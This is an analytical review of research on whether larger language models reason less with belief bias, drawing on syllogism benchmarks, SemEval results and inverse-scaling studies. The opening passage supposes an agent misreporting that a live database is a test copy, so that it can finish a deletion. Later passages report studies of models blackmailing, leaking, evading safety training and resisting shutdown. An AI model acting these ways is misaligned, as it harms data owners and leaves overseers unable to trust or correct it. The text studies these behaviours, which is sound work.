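Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to delete old records from a test copy of its customer database. The agent finds orders placed that morning, which suggests the database may be the live one. The agent should stop and ask if the database is live, but can delete the records and report success if it is a copy.

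Training probably gives the agent little practice at judging its own surroundings correctly. When a model solves a maths problem in training, a program can check the answer and reward it only if it is correct. It is much rarer for anyone to check those judgments. Larger models learn more from the feedback they get, but that doesn't help much where there is hardly any.

The agent's task also depends on the answer. If the training runs in which the model wrote "this is only a copy" usually ended with the job done and a reward, while the runs in which it stopped to ask earned nothing, reinforcement learning would make that sentence more likely, whether or not it was true. This could happen without the model wanting anything. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports a related effect. Models were trained on goals and later given prompts with principles that conflicted with those goals, and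 they wrote plausible justifications for breaking the principles.

Finally, much of what a model can say about itself comes from descriptions supplied by others. It may learn in post-training that it is careful and honest, and it may read in the prompt that it is working on a copy. Such descriptions are usually right, so they deserve some weight, but the model often can't check them. Larger models might be better at noticing evidence that a description is false, such as the morning's orders appearing in a supposed copy. But they might also be better at following prompts, and so more likely to accept a false description.

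These reasons don't apply to every question about the model. For example, if a model is asked how many of a hundred algebra problems it will get right, a developer can easily check the answer and train on it, and no task depends on a particular reply. Larger models could well do better on such questions. If they don't, questions about oneself may be difficult for some other reason.

In a cleaner test, the model would see a record of the database job, presented sometimes as its own work and sometimes as another model's, and judge whether the agent should have stopped. The facts would be the same, so a consistent difference between the verdicts would show that the model judges itself by a different standard.

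### Comparing people and improving one person

The human studies compared people of different ability, but scaling a model is more like raising one person's ability. A pattern across people can reverse within each person. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* gives the example of typing. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow typists, but each person makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn that a pattern across people is guaranteed to hold within each person only under strict conditions, which psychological data are unlikely to meet.

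The same thing could happen with ability and bias. Here are three invented people, whose scores follow two invented rules:

- Myside bias = 10 + 2 × strength of opinions − 2 × ability
- Belief-driven errors = 20 + ability − 3 × training in logic

| | Ability | Strength of opinions | Training in logic | Myside bias | Belief-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
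| Cleo | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Ana, with Ben's ability | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

A psychologist who tested Ana, Ben and Cleo would find the familiar human pattern, in which the more able people make fewer belief-driven errors but all three have the same myside bias. But when Ana's ability rises and nothing else about her changes, her myside bias falls and her belief-driven errors increase. Comparing the three people doesn't reveal this because the more able ones also have stronger opinions and more training in logic.

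Real people probably don't follow these rules, but the correlations alone can't rule them out. The rules aren't absurd either, since Stanovich and West found that the strength of people's opinions predicted their bias, and a model with more knowledge of the world might be more biased toward believable conclusions.

Training the same kind of model at a larger size is roughly like giving Ana more ability, while comparing one company's small model with another company's best one is more like comparing Ana with Cleo. A study of models from a single family can therefore provide better evidence about the effect of size than any of the human studies can about the effect of intelligence, because psychologists can't repeat a person's upbringing with only their intelligence changed.

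### Whether models have a general intelligence

The predictions also assume that scale plays roughly the same role in models as intelligence does in people. Psychologists often summarise how well people tend to do across many mental tests with the first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

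Models' scores usually correlate even more strongly than people's. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, or standard tests for models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The share was only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a more varied set of tests.

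But the scores may correlate for different reasons than they do in people. As Krakauer points out, developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same internet text as their competitors, and know which benchmarks it will be tested on. Newer models therefore do better than older ones at nearly everything. When he removed the trend over time, the component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent.

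Model size is another reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found an average correlation of .64 among 19 reasoning and language tasks, which fell to .48 after controlling for the number of parameters. So models do seem to have something like a general ability that size and release date don't fully explain, but it is less dominant than the raw scores suggest.

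Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Its analysis also found a weaker second component. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on this component because they were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that the abilities are separate and that a developer has to work on each one.

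Krakauer's data point the same way, though very weakly. The main component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later group has only four models, which is too few to establish a change.

If models have a single underlying ability, larger ones might reason more fairly about their own opinions without special training. If the abilities are separate, developers would have to train for fairness. But even strong evidence of a single ability wouldn't show that scale makes models fairer, because people also have a general factor of ability, and their myside bias seems to be largely independent of it.

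### When better models also get better training

A model's size can be hard to separate from how its developer trained it to behave. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty, flattery and acceptance of shutdown. More capable models generally behaved better. One component accounted for 60 percent of the variation in behaviour, and it correlated .72 with general capability among the 19 models scored on Epoch AI's index.

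That may be because good behaviour, perhaps including fairness toward one's own opinions, comes with capability, or because the companies with the most capable models also put the most work into training them to behave well. Comparisons within a company are less consistent. Among Alibaba's four Qwen3 models, scores rose with size, from 3.31 out of 5 at 14 billion parameters to 3.77 at 235 billion. But Mistral's Large 3 scored 2.92, the lowest of all the models, including Mistral's two smaller ones.

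Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made such comparisons for six developers with at least four models each, using two knowledge tests to measure capability. Within a developer, capability had an average correlation of −.14 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +.26 with resisting attempts to get around safety training. Models with similar knowledge scores often behaved quite differently if they came from different developers. These averages are rough because there were so few models per developer, but they give little reason to expect behaviour to improve with capability alone.

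Self-preservation was the only behaviour in Petrova and Burden's study that didn't vary with the rest. Its correlation with the general component was −.11, which is indistinguishable from zero with 24 models. This only loosely fits the prediction that questions about a model's own situation are a special case, because the scenarios tested what models did rather than how fairly they weighed evidence.

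The choice of test also matters. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning and of knowledge ranked the models in much the same order, while safety tests that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked them differently. In one question from a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A model may say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and accuracy on this test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Larger models could therefore improve on a supposed test of myside bias without becoming less biased.

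Small samples can also produce trends that aren't there. In an early sample of seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those better at recognising harmless behaviour by AI agents were more willing to carry out harmful tasks themselves. The correlation between the two safety scores was −.64, but with 18 models it was +.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

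## Logic tests in which validity and believability conflict

Researchers have given language models the same kinds of syllogism that Evans gave his students in 1983, and the best models now judge nearly all of them correctly. That accuracy makes it hard to test the prediction that larger models show less belief bias, because a model that almost never errs cannot show much bias. So the older experiments, in which every model made many mistakes, are still useful.

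### Early comparisons with people

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022; journal version 2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three logic tasks to people and to five language models from Google and OpenAI. They wrote new problems so that the problems could not have been in the models' training data.

In the easiest task, people and models completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." by choosing between "seas are bigger than puddles" and "seas are smaller than puddles". The second answer follows from the premise, even though the first is true. Both people and models mostly chose correctly, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

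People and all five models were clearly more accurate on syllogisms when logic and belief agreed. Their most common error was to accept a believable conclusion that did not follow.

The hardest task was a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a 7 with a D on its back would break the rule. Most people choose D and 3. They do much better when the rule is familiar, for instance that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The five models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of them. The models generally outperformed the human participants, most of whom did no better than chance even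 on realistic rules.

The models included medium and large versions of Google's PaLM 2. The large version was generally more accurate, but Lampinen and colleagues note that greater accuracy did not necessarily come with a weaker content effect. The medium version judged syllogisms mostly by whether their conclusions were believable. The large version recognised valid arguments well, but it also accepted some invalid ones, and it was worse at telling the two apart when the conclusion was believable. The larger model was therefore better at logic but still biased, though a single pair of models is limited evidence.

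The study also measured how confident the models were, using the gap between the probabilities (on a logarithmic scale) they assigned to their top two answers. Even on the puddles task, where believability had no detectable effect on accuracy, the models were less confident when the right answer contradicted common knowledge. Repeating this measurement on current models would be more informative than another accuracy score, because confidence doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as accuracy does.

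Eisape and colleagues (2024) compared several sizes of PaLM 2 with people. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller models and people, but they still committed some of the same fallacies as people. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, summarise this and a related study as showing that larger models make fewer mistakes but remain prone to human biases. However, not every fallacy is caused by belief bias, since some forms of argument mislead people even when the content is neither believable nor unbelievable.

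### Fourteen models and a lopsided test

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with nonsense words as terms ("All blargs are zimons"), one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as accuracy on congruent items minus accuracy on conflict items.

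The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −.57), and Poddar and colleagues conclude from this that better reasoning reduces reliance on believability.

The ceiling effect explains part of that correlation. Four of the models made errors on at most 1 percent of the items, so their gaps could not have been much above 2 points, whatever caused the errors.

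The other difficulty is the mix of items. Nonsense conclusions count as unbelievable in this test, so believable ones are scarce. The published totals imply 18 valid and 20 invalid arguments with believable conclusions, against 58 valid and 64 invalid ones with unbelievable conclusions. A program that rejected every argument would get 64 of the 82 congruent items right (78 percent) but only 20 of the 78 conflict items (26 percent). It would seem to have a belief bias of 52 points without having read a single conclusion. A program that accepted everything would score −52. For a model that ignores believability altogether, the expected gap is

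gap = 52 × (share of invalid arguments rejected − share of valid arguments accepted)

Subtracting this from the reported gap gives a rough estimate of the effect of believability itself. The table shows this estimate for eight of the models, based on their published accuracy and the share of valid arguments they accepted.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported gap | Gap expected without belief | Remainder |
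|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.9% | 20.8 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 12.9 | 13.6 | −0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | −13.7 | −24.7 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 96.0% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The largest reported bias, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, comes almost entirely from the model's tendency to answer "incorrect". After the correction, Gemma 3 has an ordinary belief bias as large as any model's in the table. Its bias had appeared reversed only because it accepts arguments too readily, including more than half of the invalid ones.

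The four Llama models, from Meta, come closest to a comparison by size, though they belong to three different releases and so differ in more than size. Accuracy rises at every step from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, while the remainder goes up and down without a trend. There is no sign here that belief affects answers less as models grow, until accuracy gets so high that the test can no longer detect the effect.

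Size also doesn't explain which models score highest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, got 99.5 percent right, far more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But reasoning training didn't guarantee a better score. The "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next scored 72.7 percent, below the ordinary version's 79.4 percent, because it labeled more than half of the valid arguments invalid.

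Poddar and colleagues' data also can't support their conclusion that the best models struggle to judge plausibility. They asked the models only whether each conclusion followed, then scored the same answers a second time, counting "correct" as a claim that the conclusion was believable. The best models got only about 52 percent on this second measure. But validity and believability agree on 82 of the 160 items, so a perfectly logical model would score 51 percent.

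### Five thousand true answers that sound false

*BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,000 valid Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, so the right answer is always "yes". The students tested in 1983 said yes to such arguments 56 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 99.1% |
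| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 59.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 20.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% |

These results can't be used to calculate a belief index because there are no believable conclusions to compare. A model that said yes to everything would score 100 percent, so a high score doesn't establish that a model reasons well. A low score could come from poor logic, from belief, or from a general reluctance to say yes to a false statement. Of the two Claude 3 models, both from early 2024, Opus was more capable but scored lower. This looks like inverse scaling, but Opus may only have been more reluctant to say yes to false statements.

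Comparisons at a fixed size are more informative. GPT-5-nano went from 69 to 99 percent when the researchers let it reason for longer before answering. Three versions of a Japanese model, llm-jp, all have 13 billion parameters, so size can't explain their different scores. The original scored 35 percent, a later version with more instruction training scored 11 percent, and the newest scored 85 percent. Some of the 11 percent version's failures were rambling answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Long reasoning isn't always necessary, because Qwen3-32B did equally well with its thinking mode off, although the prompt left it free to explain its answer.

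Nguyen and colleagues also retested GPT-4o with different prompts on 100 syllogisms it had got wrong. It got 5 right with the original prompt, 76 when the prompt warned that the argument might contradict common beliefs and asked for a strict judgment of the logic, and 87 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

This result fits Stanovich's idea that a reasoner must notice a belief interfering before setting it aside, but the warning may also have worked partly by making GPT-4o more likely to say yes. GPT-4o got 65 right when merely asked politely. Politeness gives no hint about logic or belief, so it presumably had that effect. Adding invalid arguments would settle this, because a prompt that only encourages agreement would make the model accept more of those too.

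### A score that one mistake can nearly halve

In 2026, SemEval, a yearly set of competitions for language-processing systems, included a task on belief bias. The organisers gave each team 960 English syllogisms to train on, labelled for validity and plausibility, and then tested the teams' systems on 191 new ones. Further rounds added irrelevant premises, eleven other languages, or both. Teams could use any method, so the results compare whole systems and provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

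The organisers ranked the teams by a single number:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The content effect is the average of two differences in accuracy. The first is between plausible and implausible arguments of the same validity, and it equals half the belief index when plausible conclusions are accepted more often, as they usually are. The second is between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. Both differences were 47 for the 1983 students. Combined with their accuracy of 66 percent, this would have given them a score of about 14 out of 100.

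The comparison between valid and invalid arguments may have nothing to do with belief. For example, a system that accepts every valid argument and one in ten invalid ones, regardless of content, would still have a content effect of 5.

A more serious problem is that a single mistake can sharply lower the score of a team with near-perfect accuracy. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard on which two teams with 99.48 percent accuracy scored 57.7, while a team with 97.91 percent scored 95.8. The test has 191 items, so the first two teams made one mistake each and the third made four. Those four mistakes must have cancelled out because there was one in each combination of validity and plausibility, whereas a single mistake has no others to offset it.

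Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out what content effect to expect from a system with no bias at all. Suppose it judges a share a of the arguments correctly in each of the four groups, and each group has N arguments. By chance, its measured accuracy in a group will vary with a standard deviation of 100 × √(a(1 − a)/N). The difference between two groups varies by √2 times as much. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying these together gives

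expected content effect ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

With 98 percent accuracy and 48 arguments per group, the result is 2.3, enough to push an unbiased system's score below 50. Kartáč and colleagues also compared the real entries with simulated unbiased systems. Only four entries had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. The others may still have been biased, but 191 arguments are too few to show it.

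Muhamad and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash directly whether each argument was valid, and it got 98.4 percent right with a content effect of 2.1. The formula gives 2.0 for an unbiased system of that accuracy. They still attribute some of its errors to plausibility. In their example, Gemini answered "valid" to the argument "No bikes are cars, every bike is a vehicle, therefore some vehicles are bikes", for which the official answer is "invalid".

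Gemini's answer was defensible. The task follows Aristotle in assuming that the things an argument mentions exist, so "every bike is a vehicle" implies that some vehicles are bikes. Kartáč and colleagues found arguments of this pattern among their own system's supposed errors. The official label is "invalid" because the argument doesn't have the proper form of a syllogism, even though the conclusion follows. They count only four of the system's ten errors on the test as clear mistakes. The other six depended on ambiguities, such as whether "it is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flowers are plants or only that some aren't. They also found labels in the training data that were simply wrong.

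A system that gets 98 percent right on this test makes about four errors, and some of those may be mistakes in the test itself. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues, 2026) still concludes from differences of this kind that the capacity to pick out logical relationships "scales directly with model parameters". In the round with irrelevant premises, the team's score rose from 57.5 to 100 when they replaced their base model with a larger one, but the base model had misjudged the validity of only one of 190 arguments.

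Abi Akl and colleagues found better evidence that size helps. They trained a small and a large version of Google's Flan-T5 on the same syllogisms, after which the small version judged 78 percent of held-out examples correctly and the large one 92 percent. They measured the content effect only for the large version, where it was 9.6, about twice what the formula predicts for an unbiased system. Logic therefore improved with size, but without a measurement for the small version, we can't tell whether the influence of belief changed.

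### Missing or merely unused

A model that accepts a believable but invalid argument may be unable to work out that the argument is invalid, or it may be able to but answer based on belief anyway. Attempts to correct this bias offer some evidence about which explanation is right, because some add an ability and others only bring out one the model already has.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple classifier, or probe, to detect from these activations whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible. If a probe can recover validity when the model's answer is wrong, the activations contained the information but the model didn't use it. In activation steering, the researcher adds a list of numbers to the activations while the model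 is running, to push it toward judging arguments by their form. This list is often the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of arguments.

Kartáč and colleagues report that Kim and co-workers (2025) traced the parts of several models that carry out syllogisms. Kim and co-workers found mechanisms that work regardless of content, but these are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world, which is how believability affects the answer. Shaikh and colleagues report that Valentino and co-workers (2025) used probes to find the layers most sensitive to content and steered the model there. The steering is conditional, so it depends on the argument.

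Steering doesn't change a model's weights or teach it logic, so if it makes the model better at judging whether arguments are valid, the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. But the improvement has to appear on valid arguments as well as invalid ones, because steering that only made the model answer "invalid" more often would also stop it from accepting believable fallacies.

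Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, gives a less clear answer. Shaikh and colleagues generated over 20,000 artificial syllogisms and used them to train mDeBERTa, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it. Some examples used nonsense words or symbols, so the model could not rely on believability to judge them. The model judged every English test item correctly, even without the extra training penalties designed to reduce bias, which suggests that its accuracy came from the examples.

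Syllogisms have only 256 forms, 24 of them valid, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) also reports a score of 100, from a system that identifies the form of each argument and looks it up in a table. Fine-tuning may teach a model little more than that table. The fine-tuning results show that even a small model can acquire the skill, but not whether it already had the skill or could apply it to other kinds of arguments.

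The penalties mattered more in the multilingual round, where there were more errors to remove. With ordinary fine-tuning, mDeBERTa reached 91 percent accuracy with a content effect of 8.3. Adding a penalty for uneven confidence across the four groups raised accuracy to 99 percent and reduced the content effect to 1.0. In *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method on English syllogisms, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on arguments that used placeholders instead of real things. The model reached 96.3 percent accuracy with a content effect of 2.15, which is small enough to be due to chance.

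Abstraction can also reduce the content effect without improving a model's reasoning. When Abi Akl and colleagues trained and tested Flan-T5 on logical formulas alone, its content effect was only 3.5, but it judged 66 percent of the arguments correctly. In plain English it got 93 percent right, with a content effect of 9.6. The official metric gives the two results almost the same score, 26.5 and 27.7.

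The remaining remedy takes the verdict away from the model. Kartáč and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters translate each argument into logical formulas, one sentence at a time. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, then decided whether the conclusion followed. They tried several arrangements on 500 syllogisms:

| Who judges validity | Accuracy | Content effect |
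|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, from the original sentences | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3, from its own formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 |
| Prover, from formulas in LaTeX, a common notation for mathematics | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Prover, from formulas in the prover's own notation | 86.0% | 12.2 |

Qwen3 could evidently parse the sentences, because the prover reached the right verdict from its translations 96 percent of the time. But it did badly when it had to draw the inference itself from the same formulas, so this small model seems to lack some of the logical ability the task requires. Belief could have interfered there too, because the formulas still contained recognisable words such as "electronicdevice". Replacing those words with letters would show how much of the failure is due to poor logic.

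The last row suggests that the content effect can reflect something other than belief. It was 12.2 when Qwen3 wrote the arguments in a theorem prover's notation, even though the prover has no beliefs. About 18 percent of those formulas contained syntax errors. The prover can't confirm an argument it can't parse, so these errors probably made valid arguments fail more often than invalid ones, and the calculation counts that difference as a content effect.

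Accuracy fell from 95.8 to 91.4 percent with a larger translator, a Qwen3 model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time.

Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument with letters, as in "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B", and a short program then checked the form. This raised accuracy in English from 98.4 to 100 percent. In other languages, the rewriting sometimes changed the argument's logical form. One syllogism distinguished dogs from canines, but its French version used "chien" for both, so one premise became "all dogs are dogs" and the program rejected a valid argument. Having the model put the logical structure into English first solved the problem.

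*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) combines voting by several language models with selective use of a logic solver. On the 960 training syllogisms, this reduced the content effect from 3.39 to 2.85 and raised accuracy by 0.9 percent.

All these symbolic systems need a person or a model to write the argument in a form that a program can check. This is easy for syllogisms, but nobody knows how to do it for the question of whether a study's sample was too small or its control group badly chosen, where a reasoner has to judge the strength of the evidence and can't use a prover to decide.

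## Prompts that contradict what the model learned in training

Syllogisms can contradict a model's training, and so can prompts that give a familiar symbol a new meaning, ask for an unusual ending to a proverb, or include a document with a factual error. In 2022 and 2023, researchers tested whether larger models handle such prompts better and got seemingly opposite results. Larger models stuck more closely to memorised text in one set of experiments, but in another, only large models could go against what words normally mean.

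### A proverb with the wrong ending

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners among the contest's 99 entries. The researchers use "larger" to mean trained with more compute, through either more parameters or more text.

In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model must finish a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". The researchers mark the model correct if it assigns "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". In another, Redefine, the prompt sets π to 462 and the model must give its first digit, so the right answer is 4 rather than the usual 3. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its typos. The contest organisers had people check samples of these items,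 and the checkers agreed with the official answers every time.

On Memo Trap, accuracy fell steadily with compute in most model families. GPT-4, the newest model tested, did worse than every GPT-3 model and than random guessing. On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues think larger models do worse because they have stronger memories to overcome. They cite earlier work in which a model ten times the size memorised about 19 percent more of its training data.

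### Film reviews with the labels swapped

Suppose a prompt contains 16 favourable film reviews labelled "negative" and 16 unfavourable ones labelled "positive", followed by an unlabelled review. If that review is favourable, a model that follows the examples should label it "negative", while a model that uses the ordinary meaning of the words should label it "positive".

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues swapped the labels in the prompt's examples on six two-label tasks, including sentiment and hate speech. They scored the answers by the labels' normal meaning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 percent with normal labels and 22.5 percent with all of them swapped, so it gave the swapped label 77.5 percent of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers and often stayed above 50 percent.

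GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy only fell to about chance, so a high parameter count isn't enough by itself. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002. The cleanest comparison uses Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. With every label swapped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 percent.

### One family of models, both results

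Jason Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) also tested PaLM on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. They used the original prompts, then added one solved example, and then wrote out the reasoning in that example. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the original prompts.

| Task and prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap, original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
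| with a solved example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| with example and reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Redefine, original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| with a solved example | 69.3 | 65.2 | 64.6 | 65.3 |
| with example and reasoning | 47.8 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Resisting Correction, original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| with a solved example | 96.1 | 88.8 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| with example and reasoning | 0.8 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 |

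With the original prompts, accuracy on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction falls and then rises as models get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues call this U-shaped scaling and found it on six of the eleven prize tasks. McKenzie and colleagues object that the largest PaLM still does worse than the smallest on both Memo Trap and Resisting Correction.

The smallest model is a poor baseline, though, because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other three on 780 billion. The steep drop from 1 to 8 billion parameters therefore reflects nearly twenty times as much training text as well as a larger model. Among the three larger models, which differ only in size, accuracy on Resisting Correction rises at every step, and accuracy on Memo Trap is higher for the largest model than for the smallest. Accuracy falls steadily only on Redefine, from 64.7 to 44.1 percent.

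Even that decline may not mean that the smaller models were better at setting their knowledge aside. Some Redefine items tell the model to treat a sum such as "998+109" as text, without calculating it, and then ask for its first digit. The right answer is 9, which a model that can't add would probably give anyway because it is the first digit shown. A model that can add is more likely to answer 1, the first digit of 1,107. Similarly, the smallest PaLM's 54.6 percent on Memo Trap, which is barely better than guessing, may only show that it hadn't learned the proverbs.

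Jason Wei and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the U-shape, though they call it speculative. They think each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as completing the famous quote. Small models can do neither task, medium ones do the distractor, and large ones can do what the prompt asks. This would explain why a curve turns back up, but PaLM's curve never did on Redefine with the original prompt.

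The swapped-label and prize tasks also give the model very different amounts of help. The swapped-label prompt contains 32 examples of the unusual rule, while Memo Trap and Redefine state the rule once and give no examples. One solved example raised the largest PaLM from 44 to 65 percent on Redefine and from 40 to 66 percent on Memo Trap. The two findings are compatible because larger models follow patterns from training more strongly, but are also better at picking up a contradictory pattern when the prompt demonstrates it.

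This is not the whole explanation, because examples don't always reverse the trend. McKenzie and colleagues gave some models up to 72 examples. These helped DeepMind's Gopher models on Redefine and Anthropic's models on Memo Trap at every size, but in both families the larger models still did worse than the smaller ones.

Adding written reasoning to the solved example helped a great deal on Memo Trap but only slightly on Redefine, where the largest PaLM gained 6 points. Jason Wei and colleagues wrote the reasoning by hand for each task. In the example that contains a sum, the reasoning includes a statement that the addition is unnecessary. This gives the model a way to avoid the trap, so the gain doesn't show that the model would have noticed the trap by itself.

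### Familiar text with one change

A small change to a well-known sequence can also cause trouble. In September 2024, GPT-4o was asked to write the numbers up to 30 except multiples of 13. It left out 13 but included 26. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Influence of Distractor Tasks in LMs with Prior-Aware Decoding*, give this example and suggest that such a model blends two predictions, one that takes account of the instruction and one that simply continues the familiar text. In their formula,

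p(model) ∝ p(task)^γ × p(habit)^(1−γ)

where γ is the weight on the instruction. They estimate the habit by removing the instruction from the prompt and running the model again. The task prediction can then be recovered from the other two:

p(task) ∝ p(model) × [p(model) / p(habit)]^α, with α = (1 − γ)/γ

Suppose a model gives "heavy" a probability of 20 percent with the instruction and 1 percent without it, and "fonder" gets the rest. The odds on "heavy" are 1 to 4 in the first case and 1 to 99 in the second, so the instruction multiplies them by almost 25. With α set to 1, the method applies that factor a second time. The odds become about 6 to 1, a probability of 86 percent, and the model writes "heavy".

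Douglas and his co-authors tried this on eleven models and four tasks, three of them from the Inverse Scaling Prize. It improved results in 41 of the 44 model-task combinations, typically by about 40 percentage points. The method only amplifies an effect that the instruction already has, so the instruction had already influenced these models, but too weakly. However, someone has to mark which part of the prompt is the instruction, and too large an α makes the output worse.

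GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a mistake in one list of numbers doesn't show how models in 2026 handle altered versions of famous puzzles. A good test would give a current model the famous puzzle, the altered one, and an unfamiliar puzzle that needs the same reasoning as the altered one. If the model failed only the altered puzzle, memory of the famous puzzle would be the likely cause. Image tests need the same control, because a model that reports four legs in a picture of a five-legged dog may be relying on what it learned about dogs, or it may just be bad at counting legs. Asking it about an invented five-legged creature would help distinguish these explanations.

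### Instruction tuning weakens the skill, symbol tuning restores it

In their label-swapping study, Jerry Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. Flan-PaLM followed the swapped labels less than the original PaLM did, although this training might be expected to help a model do what a prompt asks. With every label swapped, Flan-PaLM's accuracy against the correct labels stayed at or above chance at every size, whereas the original PaLM's fell to 31 percent.

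Instruction tuning improved Flan-PaLM's ability to learn a new rule from examples. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the original PaLM by 9.6 points. But tuning also made the model rely more on a label's meaning whenever it had one, presumably because the tuning tasks used ordinary labels and always rewarded reading them in the ordinary way.

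McKenzie and colleagues saw something similar on Resisting Correction, where performance declined more with scale in two model families that had been trained to follow instructions. But the effect isn't universal, since text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions and followed swapped labels better than PaLM did.

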